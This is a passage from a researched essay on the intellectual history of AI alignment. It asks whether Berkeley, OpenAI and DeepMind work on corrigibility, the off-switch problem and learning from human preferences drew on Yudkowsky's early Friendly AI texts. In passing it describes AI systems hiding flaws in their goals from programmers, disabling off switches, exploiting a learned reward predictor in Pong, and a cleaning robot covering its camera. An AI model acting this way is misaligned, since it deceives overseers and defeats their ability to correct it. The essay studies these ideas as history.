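Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited Bostrom there only for the long-term importance of value alignment. They did not cite him in *The Off-Switch Game*, which contains the argument closest to Yudkowsky's. Bostrom also used the idea mainly to explain how an AI might learn its goal, while the Berkeley researchers used it to explain why a robot would not disable its off switch. Earlier academic research on assistants with unknown goals explains the similarity at least as well as Bostrom's influence does. Influence through Bostrom is therefore graded "possible", which is higher than the Berkeley bibliographies alone would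 justify.

Bostrom carefully credited Yudkowsky, but readers who cited only Bostrom did not pass that credit on. MIRI's own researchers cited both. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, discusses a system that hides the defects in its goal from programmers who would repair them, and cites Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

### Paul Christiano before OpenAI

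Ideas could also have travelled with Paul Christiano, who worked with Yudkowsky before he helped develop the method that AI companies later used to train chatbots. He was one of four participants in MIRI's November 2012 workshop. MIRI lists five papers by him from 2013 to 2015, three of them co-written with Yudkowsky.

Those five papers are about logic and game theory, and none is about learning what people want. Their topics include how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. The first topic is close to the problem of self-trust in research on reflective stability.

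But Christiano was already thinking about that too in 2012, when he proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would decide on if they could think for as long as they liked with the help of an idealised computer. The AI would have to estimate what that person would conclude. Bostrom described this idea in *Superintelligence*. Christiano's proposal resembles the one in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, because both replace people's present wishes with what they would want after much more thought.

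Ideas also passed from Christiano to MIRI. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that conversations with him had inspired some of the topics in their research agenda. Yudkowsky was one of the people he influenced. So when Christiano and MIRI's researchers held similar views after 2012, we can't assume that he had learned them from MIRI.

Christiano also disagreed with them on several points, as Bergal (2019) reported in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. For example, he thought the evidence did not justify confident pessimism about AI. He thought that people who weren't worried yet might become worried as AI got closer to human-level intelligence.

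Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI to research alignment, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him. There he led the work on a 2017 paper about teaching machines from human preferences, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and that he used to advise.

### How a robot learned to do a backflip

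In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or describe in a formula. One of their examples was a simulated one-legged robot doing a backflip.

Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The robot tries different movements.
2. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
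3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip the person prefers. The robot practises to increase its predicted score.

The network turns scores into predictions about the person's choice with this formula:

chance of preferring clip A = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Here A and B are the clips' total predicted rewards, and e is about 2.718. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the chance that the person picks A is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to about 71%. If the person picks B, training adjusts the network to predict higher rewards for clips like B.

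With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons. On Qbert, the system never got past the first level. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues also ran tests in which a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons instead of a person. The method did poorly in these tests if all the feedback came at the start. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which made the rallies very long. The player was exploiting a predictor that had learned only part of the true reward.

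Yudkowsky warned in 2001 about AIs that pursue a fixed description of their goal even where it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by continuing to collect people's comparisons of clips during training. They also used uncertainty about the reward to choose the clips, by training several predictors and picking the clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

But the robot was trained only to increase the predicted reward, and a separate part of the program chose the questions. Unlike an AI with external reference semantics, the robot therefore had no incentive to have that prediction corrected. The 2017 paper shares Yudkowsky's general aim of learning what people want, but not his mechanism for getting an AI to accept correction.

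### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer, Michèle Sebag and others. Akrour's group had people compare whole attempts at much simpler tasks, while Christiano's group used short clips and deep neural networks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) took its method of asking for feedback from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested it only on simulated human answers. Its formula for predicting people's choices comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 statistical model and works much like Elo ratings in chess.

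Fern and Tadepalli link this work to Berkeley's, because they also co-wrote the 2014 paper on assistants with unknown goals that both Berkeley papers cite. The OpenAI and Berkeley researchers therefore shared an academic source for the problem of how a machine can help a person whose wishes it doesn't know. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that their method could be seen as a special case of Berkeley's game, one in which the human can only state preferences.

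The 2017 paper cites nothing published by the Singularity Institute or MIRI. For the concern that a system's objective might not match human values, it cites Bostrom's book, a 2016 article by Russell, and a 2016 paper on AI safety that Christiano co-wrote.

Christiano told TIME that the method had two origins. He had been thinking about alignment "for a pretty long time", and learning from human feedback seemed an early and natural step towards a solution. Meanwhile, other people, especially in robotics, had been working on how to learn rewards for tasks that are hard to specify. The bibliography mostly cites work from the second origin.

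*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the research (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), already presented the work as a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour.

The Institute may well have influenced Christiano's motive and choice of problem, though he could have been worried about AI before he met its researchers. He told TIME that in 2012 alignment was a natural subject only for people with an obsessive interest in the far future or a rare enthusiasm for AI. The Institute was one of very few places where such people met, and he was working with its researchers by the end of that year. But there is no evidence that the early Friendly AI texts influenced his method, and he didn't name Yudkowsky or the Institute when he described how it developed.

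### Shane Legg and Jan Leike

Two of Christiano's co-authors at DeepMind also had connections to the Institute. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had received a $10,000 prize from the Institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral research under Marcus Hutter. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Institute's Singularity Summit. They met Peter Thiel, a donor to the Institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors.

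Jan Leike, who also studied under Hutter, published a paper in 2016 with Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI. It was about a game theory puzzle in which agents have to predict each other's behaviour.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and Legg set out a plan for extending the 2017 method. They cited Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, so by then they knew of one version of value learning from MIRI's circle, but they had published the method itself a year earlier. Legg had much earlier opportunities to learn about Friendly AI, and he had certainly heard of the Institute's work, since he accepted its prize. We can't tell from the prize or the Summit which of Yudkowsky's ideas he knew or used, so it is only possible that those ideas influenced him or Leike.

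### Concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, does cite Yudkowsky. It describes five problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, or cover its camera so that it no longer sees any mess. It might be unable to ask people about every object before throwing it away, stick a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, or fail when it moves from an office to a factory.

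Amodei and colleagues cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter twice, each time next to Bostrom's book, as background on the long-term effects of AI. They did not cite Yudkowsky's texts from 2001 or 2004. They also tried to distance their work from the futurists, arguing that researchers could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level".

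The paper's 170 references include an online post by Stuart Armstrong and blog posts by two of the paper's own authors, and the paper says that its authors' posts inspired parts of it. It also cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on Asimov's first law. So an unwillingness to cite web documents or old research can't explain why the 2001 text is missing.

The 2001 text would have been most relevant to a short passage on reward uncertainty, in which Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might be uncertain about its reward and expect random changes to the world to be bad more often than good. This would make it cautious about having large effects. Yudkowsky proposed uncertainty for a different purpose, to make an AI accept correction. On shutting an agent down, Amodei and colleagues cited the two Berkeley papers and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, but not *Corrigibility*.

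Their acknowledgements show more contact with MIRI's circle than this suggests. They thanked Jessica Taylor (who worked at MIRI), Marcello Herreshoff (Yudkowsky's co-author on *Tiling Agents*) and Daniel Dewey for discussions and comments. But these were general thanks to a long list of people, so they don't show who suggested what.

| Paper | Cites *Superintelligence*? | Cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter? | Cites his texts of 2001 or 2004? |
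|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | Yes | No | No |
| *The Off-Switch Game*, 2017 | No | No | No |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017 | Yes | No | No |

### Four papers in the canon

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a study of how researchers think about values, gives a rough idea of which papers the field now treats as fundamental. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four "canonical" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. They found 576 papers that cited the four, and from these analysed 94 that dealt with human values.

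The oldest of the four is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The other three are about language models: *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues; *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues; and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues.

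The 2017 paper cites no early Friendly AI text, and no such citation is known in the other three. Askell and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems*, so a reader could follow the references from their paper to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. A background citation of Yudkowsky in one of the later papers would be weak evidence that human-feedback training came from Friendly AI writing, because the method already had clear academic origins by then.

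Bai and colleagues had people talk to a language model and choose the better of its answers. They trained a second model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the reward, much as Christiano and colleagues had done in their backflip experiment. They mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This was very different from following people's extrapolated wishes, which Yudkowsky's 2004 essay had proposed.

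Smart and colleagues criticise alignment researchers for treating preferences as if they were values, and trace this to economics, particularly the theory that people's choices reveal what they want. Russell cited an economist when he posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. If Smart and colleagues are right, much of this research shares a source in economics that is older than Friendly AI and unrelated to it.

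But their four papers can't represent all of alignment research. Smart and colleagues chose them partly by their own judgement, for a study of values, and none is mainly about corrigibility or reflective stability. *Corrigibility*, which isn't on their list, cites the 2008 chapter.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Singularity Summits had brought Yudkowsky together with technologists and some academics, but a later conference on AI, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, matters more for the Berkeley papers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised it. Attendees included Yudkowsky, Russell, Bostrom, Christiano, Legg, Dewey, Soares, Armstrong, Orseau and Hibbard.

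The conference came too late to have influenced *Corrigibility*, which MIRI released as a technical report in 2014, or to have prompted Russell's concern about superintelligence, which dates from 2013 at the latest. But it came before all the Berkeley papers on value alignment. Russell could have heard the argument about uncertain goals from Yudkowsky there. There is no record that he did, and he could equally have explained inverse reinforcement learning to Yudkowsky.

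The research priorities that Russell, Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that year are better evidence than the guest list. They accompanied an open letter on AI, which had 8,600 signatures by the time Amodei and colleagues cited it. Russell was therefore writing about AI safety with Dewey, who had written *Learning What to Value*, a year before Russell's group published its own theory of value alignment.

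That is documented contact between Russell and Dewey, whom MIRI's community usually credited with value learning. Russell almost certainly knew of Dewey's interest in the subject, so the lack of a citation to Dewey in the Berkeley papers is weaker evidence against his influence. Dewey could have told Russell that a machine should be uncertain about its utility function. But Russell had been working on machines that infer unknown rewards since 1998, so Dewey's influence on the Berkeley papers is no more than possible. Any such influence would trace back to the 2001 text only if Dewey had taken the idea from it.

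### What a grant can show

The Berkeley authors thanked some funders that also supported MIRI. The first paper names the Future of Life Institute, and *The Off-Switch Game* names both it and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used a donation from Elon Musk to fund research on AI safety, including projects by Russell and by MIRI. Christiano acknowledged a grant from the same programme in *Concrete Problems*. Open Philanthropy gave money to MIRI in 2016 and helped start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

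The funding shows that the funders cared about the problem, but not where the Berkeley researchers got their method. A charity that wants to end malaria may fund both a company that makes bed nets and a laboratory that develops vaccines, but that doesn't mean the laboratory got the idea for its vaccine from the company.

The other funders in the acknowledgements also show why a shared funder isn't evidence of a shared idea. The Berkeley authors thanked the US National Science Foundation, a research centre on self-driving cars, and a programme on scientific discovery run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA funded many other projects, and that doesn't suggest the Berkeley game originated in them.

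The dates are also evidence against Open Philanthropy as the source. Amodei and colleagues cited early versions of both Berkeley papers in June 2016, before Open Philanthropy announced its grant for Russell's centre that August. The Future of Life Institute's money came earlier, but the institute based its programme on the priorities that Russell had helped write, so it may have learned as much about the problem from him as he did from it.

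Grants also allowed more researchers to spend time on how to give machines the right goals. If Merton was right that discoveries become more likely when enough people are paying attention to a problem, the funders made it more likely that someone would rediscover what Yudkowsky had written in 2001.

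## Do the priority claims match the record?

Yudkowsky has claimed to have invented much of the field, beyond writing about AI early. Some years after *Corrigibility* appeared, he wrote in an online discussion that "how much of this field I invented" reflects badly on the field and is a poor sign for humanity's chances. He said he usually avoided insisting on credit because it would look bad if people traced every concept he had invented back to him.

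Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed to have invented many of the field's concepts and said that others now use them without naming him. Other people make the broader claim that he founded the field. In 2023, TIME magazine described him as widely regarded as one of the field's founders.

### Who named corrigibility?

Yudkowsky made his remark during a dispute over who coined the term "corrigibility". Koen Holtman had credited Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Yudkowsky asked why Holtman thought so. He remembered coining it himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, though he warned that his memory of his own life was "worryingly fallible".

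Another participant was 94% confident that the word came from a Facebook thread in which Yudkowsky had asked for help naming the concept. The participant couldn't find the thread at first, but noted that Christiano had also credited Miles in 2017. The comment later turned up. In May 2014, Miles had written under one of Yudkowsky's posts that he would call the idea "Corrigible Reasoning", because "corrigible" means capable of being corrected. AIs without this property would be "incorrigible".

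Yudkowsky thanked the participant and agreed that Miles had invented the word. He added that inventing a concept is different from naming it, and the participant replied that both are important. Holtman then changed his text to say that Miles had suggested a name for concepts people at MIRI had already discussed.

The Facebook comment shows that Miles proposed the word, since he wrote it five months before MIRI announced its paper. It also suggests that Yudkowsky had the concept first, because he was asking for a name for it. But Yudkowsky had misremembered a public exchange and credited himself with Miles's suggestion. He had warned that this might happen, and he conceded as soon as he saw the evidence, so there is no reason to think he was dishonest. Even so, his memory isn't enough to establish his other claims without documents.

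The origin of the concept is harder to establish. Christiano, who had worked with Yudkowsky and was in a good position to know, wrote only that he believed it "was introduced in the context of AI by Eliezer and named by Robert Miles".

The answer also depends on what "corrigibility" means. Holtman found in 2019 that people were using the word in many different ways, and he has since tried to avoid it in his technical papers. Some use it for indifference to shutdown, an idea that goes back to Armstrong's 2010 report. Others use it for an agent's tendency to doubt its own motives and defer to people, which is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001.

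### Who first called it "alignment"?

No such comment has turned up for "AI alignment". Russell and MIRI both used the language of alignment in 2014. MIRI's Soares and Fallenstein put it in the title of their research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Either side could have picked the word up from the other in conversation, but publications from the same year can't show whether that happened.

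The word "align" is also too common to be good evidence of borrowing. People already talked about aligning the interests of managers and shareholders, so anyone who needed a verb for making a machine's goals match people's could easily have chosen it.

People now also use "value alignment" for work that predates the term. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it knew of MIRI discussing "the value alignment problem" publicly and in depth as early as 2001. Yudkowsky's word at the time was "Friendliness", and Open Philanthropy referred readers to MIRI's later research agenda for a description of the problem. The credit is fair because the 2001 text does discuss how to give an AI the right goals. But a reader who sees the modern name next to that date may assume that the text also contains the modern theory.

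### Did Yudkowsky found the field?

Yudkowsky didn't found AI alignment if founding a field means being the first to state its problem. Wiener warned about giving machines the wrong purpose in 1960, and Weld and Etzioni issued their call to arms in 1994. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early work but noted that MIRI was not the first to discuss the risks of advanced AI. It described MIRI as "a relatively early and prominent promoter" that had generally said more about specific issues, such as value alignment, than people who had been discussing AI risk for longer.

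The claim is stronger if founding a field means getting other people to work on it. Open Philanthropy said that several years of informal conversations between its staff and MIRI contributed to its decision to make AI risk a focus area. It also said that MIRI had inspired or helped a number of other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work. Open Philanthropy was describing its own decision, and it criticized MIRI in the same document, so its account is good evidence that MIRI influenced where money went.

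MIRI's conversations with Open Philanthropy may therefore help explain why the field grew, but they don't explain where the Berkeley group got its ideas, because the group's first paper on value alignment came out before the grant.

Academics sometimes make the founder claim too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". They give no source for this claim. To describe the two men's views, they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in 2015, and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

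The 2025 book is poor evidence for how the field began. Roytburg and Miller say that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these philosophical concerns into a technical agenda, but that paper came out nine years before the book. They also attribute to Yudkowsky the view that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction, but in 2001 he was raising money to build a superintelligence.

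Roytburg and Miller's data can't test the claim either. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. This is good evidence that the two communities seldom work together, which was their main question. But they acknowledge that they left out the foundational work from before 2020, and that co-authorship doesn't measure what people learn from reading.

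Their list of keywords for finding safety papers includes "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", so terms from MIRI's 2014 report had become part of the field's vocabulary. The list doesn't show how many papers use them.

Another academic history of the field doesn't mention Yudkowsky by name. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes AI safety as growing out of the wider history of AI, which had borrowed ideas from mechanism design, and out of worries about a "technological singularity". It names Russell and Bostrom as prominent supporters. Three of the four researchers worked at Berkeley, one of them at Russell's own centre, so it isn't surprising that they thought of Russell. Both histories are short background sketches, and neither traces a particular idea from one person to the next.

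### Did he invent concepts now credited to others?

Yudkowsky didn't list the concepts he had in mind, so we can only test likely candidates. He has a good claim to early, informal versions of the argument about goal preservation that researchers usually credit to Omohundro and the argument about uncertainty and correction that they usually credit to the Berkeley group.

Yudkowsky has no priority claim to Russell's inverse reinforcement learning, Armstrong's utility indifference or Dewey's mathematics of value learning. His broad statement about "how much of this field I invented" is hard to test because we can't tell whether he would have included any of these.

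Yudkowsky's admirers may go further and complain that academics reinvented his work without crediting him. But academics who reinvented an idea independently didn't take it from him and couldn't have credited a source they didn't know, so the complaint must be that they should have searched harder for earlier work. That is a reasonable expectation, but to find this argument they would have had to look through a very long web document for a section called "external reference semantics", a phrase that nobody outside his circle would have thought to search for.

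Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, saw this as a problem for the whole field. They wrote that a considerable amount of interesting work never appears in peer-reviewed outlets, and that some exists only in blogs and their comments, which makes "reinventing more likely". They gave no examples, so this is a plausible explanation but not evidence that academics reinvented Yudkowsky's ideas. They also noted that MIRI had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work, and academics can't fairly be blamed for not citing work that was never published.

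The complaint would also apply to MIRI. *Corrigibility* doesn't cite the 2001 text, and Yudkowsky was one of its authors.

Some academics may have had a reason not to credit MIRI. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". That fear could have led a researcher to use one of Yudkowsky's arguments without naming him, or to avoid reading him at all. It doesn't seem to have had much effect on the Berkeley group, which cited *Corrigibility* in 2016 and used its terminology.

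### How good was MIRI's technical work?

Someone can be early without being technically ahead. Before deciding on a grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research, and asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) took part. Daniel Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda behind the results.

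Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In one summary of its advisers' view, Open Philanthropy said the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The reviewers disagreed about one unpublished paper. They made an exception for another, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written.

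Open Philanthropy therefore decided to give MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it was uncertain about its assessment, partly because people clearly qualified to judge the work were hard to find.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had much more time to discuss it with MIRI's researchers. The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the work was weak. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, still called the reviews "a very valuable record" of how experts had responded. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, and recalled its earlier reservations in the announcement.

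All four advisers, Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had recently written *Concrete Problems* with two other researchers, so they were not neutral outsiders. *Concrete Problems* set out a rival approach to AI safety based on existing machine learning. There was a strong consensus that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

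The review doesn't show whether the early Friendly AI texts were original, because all five results were from 2015 or later. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so *Tiling Agents* and *Corrigibility* were also left out. But the review is evidence against one version of the reinvention story, in which MIRI had already solved the technical problems and the universities were slowly catching up.

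The same advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for describing the value alignment problem early, though they doubted its progress on solutions. The 2001 text supports a similar distinction between describing the problem and solving it, since it has no formal model.

### Critics who stress the same ancestry

Some of the field's strongest critics also emphasise its futurist origins. In 2024 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for trying to build artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the argument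 on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Truthdig's discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* uses Bostrom to illustrate how the movements are connected. According to the discussion, he took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, is a close colleague of Goertzel, and has very close ties to the Rationalist and effective altruist communities.

Many of the contacts behind this history are real, and Extropians were among the first readers of the 2001 draft. But Gebru and Torres are mainly interested in why people want to build AGI rather than who first worked out how to control it. Shared mailing lists and offices are good evidence that people knew each other and might have shared values, but they aren't evidence that Russell got a method for inferring rewards from the Extropians.

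In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything, and describes the bundle as "a loosely connected group of beliefs". That looseness is a particular problem when tracing one argument, because knowing that a researcher belongs to the group doesn't show which of its texts they have read.

Even proof that academic researchers drew on early Friendly AI writing wouldn't show that their ideas are wrong. The off-switch theorem follows from its assumptions whether an Extropian or a Berkeley professor thought of the argument first. The field's origins are more relevant to questions about motives and priorities, such as why a funder might care more about future superintelligence than about the harm AI does now.

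Both admirers and critics can gain from exaggerating Yudkowsky's influence. If the whole field comes from him, an admirer can credit him with all its successes, and a critic can discredit the field by discrediting him and his friends. Neither has much reason to mention Wiener's article in *Science* or the economists who were inferring preferences from choices before Yudkowsky was born. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that he was so influential.

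### What studies of the whole field can show

The large quantitative studies of AI safety don't settle whether academic research drew on early Friendly AI writing or rediscovered its ideas, because they measure other things. Juric and colleagues counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in three academic databases, adjusting their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015, the year after Bostrom's book came out. But AI was also improving quickly and spreading into everyday products, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the increase.

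Their topics show how much the founder claim depends on how the field is defined. The largest source of growth was interpretability, the study of why an AI system produces a particular result. They also counted papers on fairness, privacy and resistance to malicious inputs. Friendly AI is not a plausible origin for most of this research. It is a much more plausible origin for value alignment, which they thought was the most important topic in the long term but which had only recently begun to grow "from relative obscurity".

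In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) used a narrower definition and a wider range of sources, collecting alignment research from websites as well as journals and conferences. They found several subfields growing in parallel. The full version, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), gives the size of each part of the collection.

| Type of text | Number | Share |
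|---|---|---|
| Posts on the Alignment Forum | 2,138 | 35% |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 22% |
| Full-length papers | 1,079 | 18% |
| Entries from public wikis | 582 | 10% |
| Transcripts of lectures and interviews | 494 | 8% |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | 7% |
| Books | 23 | Less than 1% |

Fewer than one in five of these texts were papers. A forum post may be much shorter than a paper, so the table exaggerates how much of the research took place online, but a study based on academic databases would still miss a great deal. *Unintentional AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research.

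A few people also wrote a large share of the material. In a forum summary of the study, Kirchner and colleagues identified six researchers with more than 60 articles each. Ideas can spread through such a small group without citations, because its members read each other's posts and meet at the same workshops. However, Kirchner and colleagues grouped texts by subject, and two texts on the same subject can have unrelated origins.

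*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used groups of papers linked by citations to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Only reward learning is close to the subject of the Friendly AI texts, and a cluster of papers on it could have grown entirely out of Ng and Russell's work from 2000. Someone would still have to read the papers and check their bibliographies to find out whether any of them used Yudkowsky's ideas.

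### Do academic surveys cite the 2001 text?

A survey article is a better place to look for *Creating Friendly AI* than an ordinary research paper, because a survey is meant to cover the literature. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists neither *Creating Friendly AI* nor *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, though it lists six other works with Yudkowsky as sole or first author. The six are the 2008 chapter, a 2002 web page about whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, two LessWrong posts, a 2017 essay and a paper on decision theory.

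The authors cited several other web documents, so they can't have left out the 2001 text for being one. Their reference list goes back to David Hume in 1738, so they weren't interested only in recent work. They also had a good opportunity to find the text, since they recommend Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier survey, which cites it, and thank Sotala for comments on their own.

The corrected references for that earlier survey also include the 2004 essay. In them, Sotala and Yampolskiy list eight works by Yudkowsky, eight by Hibbard and eleven that Goertzel wrote or co-wrote. They knew the early literature well and treated Yudkowsky as one of several people proposing ways to make AI safe.

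The clearest example of an academic survey citing *Creating Friendly AI* had a MIRI employee as its lead author. Everitt and colleagues may have seen it cited there and decided that they didn't need it. They credit *Corrigibility* with the term for an agent that cooperates when people try to fix it, and Bostrom and Omohundro with the argument that agents will preserve their goals. Their survey gives no source for that argument from before 2007.
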